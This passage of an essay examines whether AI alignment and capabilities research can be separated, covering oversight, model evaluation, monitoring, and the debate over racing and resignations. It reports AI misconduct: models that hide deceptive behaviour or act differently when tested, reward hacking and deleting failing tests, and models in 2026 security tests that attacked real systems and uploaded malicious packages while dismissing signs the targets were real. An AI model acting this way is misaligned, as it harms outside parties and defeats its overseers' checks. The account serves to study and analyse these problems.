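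In a separate experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories did not focus on blackmail.

These are some of the best results on making alignment carry over, but they come from one company's tests of its own models, mostly the smaller ones. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, though that training was itself aimed at making the model harmless. Pachocki worries about a harder case, in which a model that starts out with good principles may learn, under enough pressure to achieve very difficult objectives, to bend them until they permit whatever works. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim to have solved this, and say their methods would not stop a model from learning to reward hack if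 its practice tasks encouraged it.

Outside evidence is mixed too. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behavior on a wide range of tests. They succeeded with one small open model but got much weaker results with others. They suspect their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

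Anthropic's interpretability team studies what goes on inside trained models. Lindsey (2026) wrote in the team's December *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This general assessment is compatible with the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*, where the most obvious kind of training also generalized poorly. But it suggests that seven months later, Anthropic still could not count on the better methods to work broadly.

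### Supervising work that people cannot judge

All these methods need a way to tell good behavior from bad. Kutasov and colleagues had trouble with this even in their simple dilemmas. They tried choosing training examples with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. The result was worse than the 15% they got by using a language model to screen out bad examples. They think the preference model was poor at judging how an AI should act in such situations.

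Checking an AI's work gets harder as the work becomes more difficult. An experienced programmer can check a short program by reading it, but when an AI knows a subject better than any available reviewer, a subtle error or a deliberate deception in its research plan may look like good work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) distinguishes failures that researchers can measure from those they can't. Public benchmarks exist for many failures, such as deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks, so researchers can measure whether a fix works. Where no such measure exists, they have to rely on human judgment, which can miss mistakes.

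Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to extend human judgment, often with the help of other AI systems. For example, one model might point out flaws in another's work, and a person would then decide whether the criticism is right. Anthropic reported an early experiment in 2022 in which people did better at a task with a language model's help. Researchers often test such methods on questions with known answers. They hide the answers from the participants and check whether the AI's help brings the participants closer to them.

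It is less clear how far this can go. According to *Returning to ARC*, a post about the Alignment Research Center, even people who are optimistic about monitoring AI systems typically expect it to break down eventually, when people with only untrusted advice cannot recognise malicious behavior even after someone points it out. The post adds that nobody knows when this will happen, and that different methods may well fail at about the same time. Experiments with known answers cannot settle the matter, because they use questions that somebody can already judge.

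### Verifying the result

After training a model, developers need to find out what it is like, which they usually do by testing its behavior from the outside. Anthropic's Petri, for instance, uses AI agents to invent test situations for another model, so researchers can examine far more of its behavior than they could by writing every test themselves.

The main weakness of this approach is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. The score was therefore poor evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

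To deal with this, Anthropic's researchers examined the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent what a neural network is processing. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to an idea. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Lindsey's team adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during its pre-release audit to counter its awareness of being tested. The auditors could then observe the model when it was less inclined to treat the situation as a test.

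A model's written chain of thought offers a view between these two. Monitoring it is OpenAI's main bet for checking alignment. Pachocki argues that if training rewards only the final result, not the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. But OpenAI's tests suggest that this method is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models can also do more without writing out any reasoning. Lindsey reports the same trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems this way. The team gives this as a reason to develop ways to monitor activations directly.

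Researchers can test these checks on models with known faults. In early 2024, Anthropic trained models to act maliciously in secret and found that its safety training did not reliably remove the deception. A few months later, it reported that a simple measurement of the models' activations could detect when they were about to misbehave. *AuditBench* (2026), also from Anthropic, is a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors for auditors to find. Planting faults is a sensible way to compare methods, but planted faults may be easier to detect than ones that arise by accident.

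### Intrusions during security tests

In 2026, Anthropic discovered four cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that required them to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

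The models had the skill to operate for hours in systems nobody had prepared for them, but they lacked the restraint their developers intended. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and real systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real, but when Anthropic reran the case from the same point, it usually carried on.

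The false instructions do not seem to explain all of this. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, but by September Anthropic thought it had taken those statements too much at face value. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger and stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to identify it as coming from a real system.

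Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that they had been reckless about harm. It did not find that they had secret goals. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which pursued the wrong goal altogether, the models kept working on the exercise they had been given. They did not try to hide what they were doing, but they ignored limits that any responsible security tester would have observed. None of the instructions had said which systems they were allowed to attack.

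Pachocki suspects that recent incidents involving another company's model were an example of training pressure distorting good principles. Anthropic's evidence on this is inconclusive. The company found the same biased reasoning in records of the models' reinforcement learning, but it did not become more frequent as training went on, and the investigation did not identify a single root cause.

The incidents also exposed weaknesses in supervision and verification. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Its researchers later tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but these missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

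Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the situation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models did so only after writing that they were in a simulation. They were right in this case, so it is hard to tell what they would do on the real internet.

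## The view that the two should be kept apart and alignment put first

Some researchers think that anyone worried about advanced AI should stay out of capabilities research until people know how to align much stronger systems. Few of them oppose AGI itself, and leading proponents of the view say that never building it would be a tragedy. They worry that capabilities research will shorten the time available for alignment research, so that a system that could cause a catastrophe arrives before anyone knows how to align it.

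### Bostrom's principle

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) is about dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom doubted that anyone could prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed. People violate bans, and if the banned technology were something like a destructive machine that copies itself, a single violation could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order.

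He therefore proposed differential technological development: slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. The order of development matters because people usually learn to handle a technology by trial and error, and nobody can learn from an existential disaster.

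*Differential technology development*, a 2022 preprint, distinguishes safety technologies, which change the dangerous technology itself, from defensive technologies, which reduce its risks without changing it. Alignment is a safety technology, while software that is harder for an AI to hack would be a defensive one. It also includes substitutes, which offer similar benefits with less risk.

Bostrom (2002) listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help with other threats, particularly tiny self-copying machines. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now classify it that way, and wonders whether opinion follows whichever danger people are discussing most. Nielsen also notes that a missile shield looks defensive but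 could tempt its owner to strike first. The principle is sensible, but applying it requires forecasting what a technology will do, and informed people often disagree about that.

Bostrom treated a development as neutral for security if it helps offense and defense equally. It seems to follow that research is good on balance if it helps alignment more than capability, and Hendrycks and Mazeika later proposed a version of this test that uses measurements. Nate Soares thinks this inference is usually wrong.

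### Soares's argument about time

In 2022, Soares was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit and one of the oldest groups working on alignment. He had occasionally heard people defend their capabilities research by saying that it advanced alignment more than it advanced capabilities. He answered that alignment needs two kinds of labor, and that such research usually provides the kind that is easier to get.

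He illustrated this with invented numbers, supposing that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. That would take 180 people five years or, more realistically, 1,800 people ten years, if only a tenth of them do the job properly and only half the time. The other 100 person-years form four chains of 25 years each. Every step in a chain depends on the one before, so adding people cannot shorten the chain.

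Suppose AGI is 26 years away. If the four chains start now and run side by side, they finish a year before it arrives. Now suppose a project would complete all 900 years of parallel work at once but bring AGI two years closer. Each chain would then be a year short of finishing when AGI arrives. Researchers would have done 996 of the 1,000 person-years of work, but they still wouldn't know how to align AGI.

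The 900 person-years contribute nothing to this conclusion. It depends on the length of the longest chain compared with the time left.

| Longest chain | AGI in 26 years | AGI in 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | Finished, 11 years to spare | Finished, 9 years to spare |
| 25 years | Finished, 1 year to spare | 1 year short |
| 40 years | 14 years short | 16 years short |

Losing two years changes the outcome only in the middle row. With short chains the loss does no harm, and with very long ones alignment fails either way. Nobody knows how long the chains are, so the risk in losing two years is that they would have decided whether alignment succeeded.

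Suppose the longest chain is equally likely to take any length of time up to 50 years. Researchers then have a 52% chance of finishing it within 26 years and a 48% chance within 24. Suppose also that their chance of finishing the parallel work is independent of this. If that chance was 95% without the project, the project lowers the overall chance of success from about 49% to 48%. But if it was only 50%, the project raises the overall chance from 26% to 48%. So Soares's argument also depends on his other premise, that parallel labor isn't the bottleneck.

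Some capabilities researchers predict that talent and money will pour into alignment once dangerous systems are close. Soares argues that this would quickly supply a great deal of parallel labor, but could not supply decades of time. He expects only a handful of years between the first weak AGI and a disaster, because several groups would make the same discoveries, companies are bad at keeping secrets, and some enthusiasts would press on regardless.

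His evidence for the long chains comes from the history of science. Einstein's general relativity took years of one person's thought, and Soares doubts that a crowd could have produced it in a few months. He also thinks fields often build on slightly wrong concepts until a younger generation finds better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however many people join.

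On this account, observing how current models behave is mostly parallel work, since many teams can run tests at once. This would include most of the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*. Developing theories of what it means for a mind to have a goal is more serial. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) had already argued that researchers cannot clear up some confusions before others. It added that AGI may not require such understanding, because evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error. If so, capabilities research can succeed without the theory that alignment needs.

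The historical examples make long chains plausible, but they do not show that alignment research involves any. Soares has not identified four problems that must take 25 years each, and readers of his argument have asked for a precise definition of serial research. His model also assumes that researchers work at human speed. AI systems that could do conceptual work much faster would complete the same chains in less time.

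Soares makes an exception for some theoretical work that might also advance capabilities. He thinks it is worth the risk because more of its alignment progress has to be made in sequence, and because the people doing it are less likely to publish a dangerous result. He objects to spending time on work that could be done in parallel, but does not insist that alignment research have no effect on capabilities.

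### Keeping results private

Four years before Soares published these numbers, MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning it would keep the results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit from doing so.

MIRI explained the problem with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic calculates a lower and an upper bound for each result, so users know how large the error could be. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster, and an alignment discovery like that would be safe to share. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can recognize a cat in a photograph, although the theory itself cannot. MIRI thought a good theory of alignment might turn out like either of them, and that it could take years to find out which.

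MIRI also expected secrecy to speed up its own work. Some of its researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose effect on capabilities they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside. MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money, get outside criticism and help researchers elsewhere, but it still expected to work significantly faster overall.

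Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI's experiment with secrecy would at least show others the consequences. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. But a secret research program is hard to judge from outside, and MIRI's evidence that secrecy helped was mostly its researchers' accounts of their own thinking. By the time of its *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, MIRI was turning from technical research to policy and public outreach. The logic is similar, since slowing capabilities research is the other way to give alignment more time.

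Rob Bensinger's *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* (2022), which paraphrases Soares, urged companies to stop capabilities research or at least stop publishing it. They should not even announce that something works without explaining how, it argued, because other researchers search more efficiently once they know there is something to find. It said private research still brings AGI closer, since information leaks, but perhaps by much less. Bensinger and Soares tentatively ranked Anthropic a little ahead of OpenAI and DeepMind, partly because Anthropic published less, but thought all three were doing harm overall.

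### Avoiding capabilities jobs

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, applies the same reasoning to careers. As a rule of thumb, it recommends avoiding work whose main effects include bringing very powerful AI closer while nobody knows how to build it safely. It describes training larger models on more data as probably the worst work of this kind. Fine-tuning and building applications are less of a concern, though good products attract investment that pays for larger models.

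80,000 Hours is less strict than Soares. It accepts that RLHF has arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it has this effect. It also thinks some safety and security jobs at AI companies are among the best available. For *Anonymous advice*, it asked experts whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities, and published 11 answers. These varied widely and sometimes contradicted 80,000 Hours' own advice.

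The question became more public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a statement reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he described three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, which is plainly capabilities research, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe.

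Others think that even safety staff should leave frontier AI companies. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move to METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. A month later, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that he had once told himself the dangers were remote and that others would find fixes in time, because he wanted to continue the work he loved.

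### Whether one researcher matters

One objection is that a single person's choice makes almost no difference, because thousands of people work on AI and if one turns down a job, someone else will take it. A young researcher who avoids capabilities work may also give up the best training available and end up less useful to alignment.

Bensinger answers that small delays add up, so people can do some good without waiting for an agreement. Nearly everyone's effect on alignment is tiny too, and people don't usually take that as a reason to ignore whether it helps or harms. 80,000 Hours adds that a company's first choice for a job will probably do it better than its second, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that companies are short of talent, so another recruit means more work gets done.

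These answers deal well with the point about size. A harder objection is that if everyone who worries about AI leaves capabilities research, only those who don't will remain. One critic of Soares guessed that if the most concerned fifth of the field left, progress would slow by only 5 to 10%, and the remaining researchers would take warnings less seriously when it mattered most. If AGI were ten years away, that slowdown would delay it by roughly six months to a year.

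Soares would value the extra months. He and Bensinger acknowledge that some companies are more careful than others, but think the harm from speeding up AGI easily outweighs that advantage. Benton adds that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, which is another reason to doubt what careful employees can achieve. The disagreement is about how much influence such employees have inside a company. Resignations do not settle it, because some employees lost confidence in their influence and left, while others with similar fears stayed.

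### Whether alignment needs more capable models

Another reply is that some alignment problems appear only in capable systems, which is a large part of the companies' case for working on frontier models. There is good evidence that such problems exist. For example, researchers could not have used GPT-3 to study an agent that breaks into real computers and spends hours explaining away the evidence that the computers are real.

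According to Bensinger, Soares agrees that more capable models would teach researchers new things about alignment, and that researchers cannot finish the alignment work before AGI exists. But he thinks some errors would be fatal, so researchers need to know in advance which ones to avoid. He wants them to reach AGI with a detailed plan that needs only moderate changes, and he thinks a few hurried years would not be enough to invent the whole field. He also expects a sudden jump in capability, the "sharp left turn", to make earlier experiments a less reliable guide.

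Bensinger also wrote, in December 2022, that researchers already had plenty of models to study and that their understanding lagged far behind what those models could do. Later models have since shown failures that the models of that time were too weak to produce, and researchers would have missed these if capabilities work had stopped then. But researchers do not fully understand the newer models either. Anthropic, for example, could not find a single root cause for its models' intrusions, and a pause in capabilities research would not have prevented anyone from continuing to look for one.

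### The compute overhang

Delay might also make later progress more sudden. Computing power could keep accumulating while AI developers held back, and they could then use it all at once. People call this stock of unused computing power a compute overhang or a hardware overhang.

If the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year and developers pause for three years, their next run could use eight times as much as their last. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, the model's loss would fall by about 10% in one step, instead of about 3% a year for three years. Researchers would not get to study the models in between, which 80,000 Hours considers especially useful because they resemble dangerous systems without yet being dangerous.

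One answer is that chip manufacturers expand production because AI companies buy everything they can make, so a pause that reduced demand would also slow the accumulation of computing power. If computing power doubled only every two years during the pause, the next run could use 2.8 times as much instead of eight, and the loss would fall by about 5%. This answer is weaker if only a few careful developers pause, because their competitors would keep buying chips.

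Soares's distinction between serial and parallel work suggests another answer. Gradual progress gives many researchers a series of useful models to test, which is mostly parallel work, while a pause gives theorists more years for serial work. Someone who thinks those years are scarcer than chances to test models should accept faster progress after a pause, provided that the pause delays AGI. If developers caught up fully as soon as it ended, alignment research would have gained no time and lost the intermediate models.

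## The view that the two advance together

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that alignment research needs capabilities research, because people learn to make powerful AI systems safe by building them and working with them. If so, a safety-minded researcher who avoids frontier systems gives up the best place to study the problem. Both companies also worry that capabilities could advance faster than safety, so they still distinguish the two.

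### OpenAI's "false dichotomy"

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement from February 2023, OpenAI wrote that it often has to make progress on safety and capabilities together, and called it "a false dichotomy to talk about them separately". It said that the two are correlated in many ways and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to rise.

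OpenAI's wish for a rising ratio of safety progress to capability progress depends on the distinction it had just played down. Nobody could know whether the ratio had risen without being able to tell the two apart. Showing that they are correlated also requires measuring each separately.

OpenAI may have meant only that the same people have to do both kinds of work. One training run can make a model both more skilled and better at following instructions, and researchers can then test it for each. But a company that wants the ratio to rise has to give more staff and computing power to the projects it predicts will mostly help safety, which again requires sorting research into kinds.

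A rising ratio is also a weak goal. Suppose each unit of capability needs one unit of safety progress to make it safe. A company achieves 10 units of capability and 1 of safety in one year, then 20 and 3 in the next. The ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.15, but the company falls 9 units further behind in the first year and 17 in the second. Soares would add that the ratio doesn't account for time. His imaginary project had an excellent ratio but hadn't finished alignment when AGI arrived.

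OpenAI's main argument for releasing increasingly capable systems was that a gradual transition to AGI is safer than a sudden one, because it gives people and governments time to adapt and helps developers avoid situations where they have only one chance to get something right. OpenAI said it would change its plans significantly if the risks of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. It also thought that the leading developers might one day need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use for new models.

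In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had once pictured AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It had therefore withheld GPT-2 at first, with more caution than the model's power warranted. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, each teaching developers how to make the next one safe. If progress is continuous in this way, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

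That conclusion depends on the assumption that progress is continuous, which Soares rejects. OpenAI acknowledged that people saw the release of ChatGPT as either a setback for safety or a chance to learn, depending on the kind of progress they expected. It also conceded that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones, and that nobody has proved that greater intelligence can help align a superintelligence.

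The company also hoped to learn how to optimize safety and capability "under a unified objective". It did not give a formula, but the simplest would be a weighted sum,

*J* = *C* + λ*S*

where *C* is a score for capability, *S* is a score for safety, and λ is the amount of capability the developers would give up for one more unit of safety. Merging the two into one objective therefore doesn't remove the distinction, since someone still has to measure *S* and choose λ. OpenAI acknowledged that safety is harder to measure than skills such as solving math problems, and therefore harder to optimize. Training on such a sum would tend to improve whatever the two scores capture and neglect the parts of safety that they miss.

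In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which Reuters reported had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The decision makes sense only if a capable model can lack alignment and tests can detect that.

### Anthropic's three kinds of research

Anthropic started with a similar belief in learning by experiment, but in 2023 it distinguished between kinds of research more explicitly by sorting its technical projects into three categories.

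| Category | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Make AI systems generally better at any task | More efficient language models, better reinforcement learning algorithms |
| Alignment capabilities | Develop new ways to train AI systems to be helpful, honest, harmless and reliable | RLHF, Constitutional AI, debate between AI systems, reducing bias |
| Alignment science | Find out whether AI systems are really aligned, and whether the training methods will still work on stronger ones | Interpretability, tests that language models write for other models, tracing a model's answers back to its training data |

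Capabilities research would make the coding agent that deletes failing tests better at finding bugs. Alignment capabilities research would look for training that stops it from deleting the tests, and alignment science would check whether it still deletes them when the deletion seems unlikely to be noticed. Anthropic compared alignment capabilities research to the blue team in a security exercise, which builds defenses, and alignment science to the red team, which looks for holes in them.

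The categories of research overlap. Anthropic placed some of its work on honesty between the two alignment categories and listed red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, in both. Methods for training aligned models are also often commercially valuable, which is why people argue about whether RLHF was really safety research, though Anthropic thinks it was.

The company expected the value of each kind of alignment work to depend on how hard the problem is. If alignment is fairly easy, the company's work on training methods may be its most important contribution. If it is harder, developers will depend more on finding flaws in those methods. If it is nearly impossible, researchers would need alignment science to make the case for halting the development of advanced AI.

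Anthropic's policy of generally not publishing capabilities work also relies on these categories, because someone has to classify a result before deciding whether to release it. The company was similarly cautious with its first Claude model, trained in spring 2022. It used the model for safety research at first, and began releasing Claude to the public only after the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

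### The case for working at the frontier

Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on frontier models:

- Many of the most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI and debate, work only on large models.
- Researchers worry mostly about future models, so they need to know how safety methods and a model's behavior change as models grow.
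- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

Anthropic builds its own models because it believes renting access to another company's would not be enough. Interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all require researchers to work on a model's internals.

Later events support parts of this case. No small model would have revealed the failures behind the 2026 intrusions. Samyani and Jozdien also had trouble repeating one model's results on others, which is a reason to test methods on the models that matter. But a lot of good alignment research doesn't need frontier models. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization with tiny agents, and Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude models that Anthropic had already surpassed.

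Anthropic's reasons are also better arguments for having access to frontier models than for advancing the frontier. A company could study all four matters on models that only match the best its rivals have released. Anthropic called this a difficult trade-off. It did not want research meant to improve safety to speed up the spread of dangerous technology, but it also thought that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with outdated systems. As part of its answer, it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond certain capability levels only if they could meet safety standards.

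By 2026, Anthropic was describing its strategy as a "race to the top". Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) recounts an October exchange in which Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked why anyone should trust the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that building the technology responsibly at the frontier raises the standard for others.

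In its IPO filing, Anthropic was less confident. In a passage that Carpenter (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, the company warned investors that its capabilities might "outpace our safety, alignment, and security measures", and that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress until afterwards. So alignment and capabilities may advance together but at different speeds.

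### The charge of racing

Critics object that this reasoning lets companies race to build a technology while warning everyone that it is dangerous. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine the oil company ExxonMobil saying that preventing climate change is a core value. The imagined company promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, but plans to keep pumping oil until then.

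Alexander considered a difference between AI and global warming. Every bit of warming does some harm, but AI may be harmless until it reaches a certain level, and early chatbots hurt nobody. He answered that chatbots "burn timeline" because they attract money and advance the technology, which brings the dangerous systems closer. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. Alexander thought they had probably overreacted, but if they were right, alignment researchers had eight years left instead of 20.

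He also pointed out that OpenAI's case for a gradual transition did not support how fast the company was moving. A developer who took that case seriously would release a model, then wait for society to adapt and for researchers to learn from it before releasing another. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and was about to announce GPT-4.

Alexander guessed at the unstated arguments behind this. In one of them, the careful developers are two years ahead of the reckless ones. If they pause now, alignment researchers get two years with fairly weak models before the reckless developers catch up. If they pause just before AI becomes dangerous, researchers get two years with much more informative models.

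Suppose, for illustration, that a year of research is worth one unit now and three units just before the danger. A two-year pause would then gain two units today or six units later. Keeping the lead in order to pause later is worthwhile if the chance of both still having it and using it for safety is above one in three. If the competition also brings the danger three years closer, it loses another three units, and the chance has to be above five in six.

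Alexander doubted that the chance was so high. DeepMind and then OpenAI had thought they were establishing a lead, but competitors had caught up with both. Alignment researchers told him they already had as much work as they could handle with existing models. The plan also relied on companies to give up profits for safety later, when the stakes would be highest.

He also considered the argument that an early, frightening failure might provoke a serious response while there was still time. The 2026 incidents have partly tested this. They led the UN Security Council to hold a meeting in September, where, by Bengio's account, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined him in saying that AI development needs to slow down. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed an open letter about pacing frontier AI development, which 1,224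 employees of frontier companies had signed. But Anthropic released stronger models two months after the meeting. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), Bengio complained that the companies admit catastrophic risks, have no convincing technical solutions, and say they are locked in a race.

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public statement against Anthropic. The statement objects that the company is trying to build self-improving AI before anyone else, although the company warns that such AI could escape human control and concentrate power. It acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic because the company presents itself as a safety company. It also accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests.

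The statement appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and that the statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week. Soares signed it, and so did Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different aims can agree that a company is untrustworthy without agreeing on what it should do, so the signatures are weak evidence about whether safety research needs frontier models.

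The charge that Anthropic broke its pledges is more damaging. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* the Center for AI Safety's claim that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In 2023, Anthropic had offered such commitments as a safeguard against the danger its critics describe.

Amodei's "race to the top" is Anthropic's general answer to such criticism. It has some support, since safety practices do spread between companies. OpenAI says that its framework for managing severe risks helped inspire commitments that 16 leading developers signed. But competition can also weaken safety practices, as Benton argued. It did so at Anthropic if the company weakened its pledges because its rivals had made no similar ones.

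### Whether safety staff should leave

In an October 2026 letter, Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He accepted that they have real reasons to stay, including access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. But he thought their work was not slowing the race enough, partly because safety sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's belief that only it would use such AI morally. He thought neither country, nor any of the companies, was ready to build it safely.

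Asking alignment researchers to quit, and not only capabilities researchers, makes sense if OpenAI is right that the two kinds of work advance together, because an alignment researcher at a frontier company then also helps it build and sell the next model.

Alexander argued against this kind of advice in *Against SURA* (2026), using his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". His definition, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), covers the view that safety-minded companies and countries should stop even if others carry on, and that employees should quit "regardless of whether they're in capabilities or alignment roles".

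In a later reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander wrote that his first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If neither happens, he wants those companies to stay as far ahead as they can, use the lead to make their most powerful AI safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to overtake them. This is close to the argument about leads that he had doubted in 2023. In Mowshowitz's summary of the case, a worldwide pause probably won't happen, and a large share of the good outcomes come from this fallback, which resignations would damage.

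A simple formula helps to locate the disagreement. The chance that things go well is

*P* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*c*

where *q* is the chance of a worldwide pause, *a* is the chance of success with one, and *c* is the chance of success if the race continues. Suppose that *a* is 90%, and that a wave of resignations would raise *q* from 10% to 15% but lower *c* by a tenth of its value.

| Chance of success if the race continues | *P* if staff stay | *P* if staff leave |
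|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 52% |
| 5% | 14% | 17% |

With these invented numbers, leaving is better whenever *c* is below one in three. Bengio and Alexander differ mainly over *c*, the factual question of how likely safety work inside the leading companies is to succeed during a race. Bengio believes no company is anywhere near ready, in which case staying protects very little, while Alexander thinks the chance is large enough to be worth protecting.

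The evidence does not settle this. Anthropic has greatly reduced some kinds of misbehavior in its tests, which gives some hope, but its audits gave no warning of the 2026 intrusions. It is also uncertain how resignations affect *q*. Mowshowitz thinks it is obvious that public resignations work, and Coxon's did prompt Benton to explain his own departure within days. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks that stopping unilaterally would make even a worldwide pause less likely. If he is right, staying is better in both rows of the table.

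Other objections to Alexander do not depend on these estimates. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's fallback amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls for American dominance. In both cases, he says, people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build a dangerous technology before anyone else. He grants that Alexander's version is much more thoughtful, but says that thoughtful motives do not change what the companies would do.

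Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes an option between stopping permanently and continuing to race. One company would halt its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if the others did not follow. It would lose some of its lead but keep the people needed for Alexander's fallback. The company would have to decide which of its work counts as capabilities research, but Irving expects this to be much easier within one company than across several, because a single company can define the pause by its existing teams and projects.

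## Proposals to draw the line differently

A company that paused its capabilities research, as Irving suggests, would need a rule for deciding which projects to stop. *Alignment and capabilities*, a question for readers of both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how people see the difference between the two kinds of work. It starts with the example of a chess program that wins more often, which is both more capable and does more of what its maker intends.

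Christiano's definition covers the chess program because it considers only what a system is trying to do, but the question was also about research. Many techniques proposed for alignment have also improved capability. In a 2018 experiment, for example, researchers tested debate between AI systems as a way to align AI with human goals, and found that it also made image classification more accurate. Companies want systems that do what users ask, so the questioner wondered whether alignment was more neglected than capabilities.

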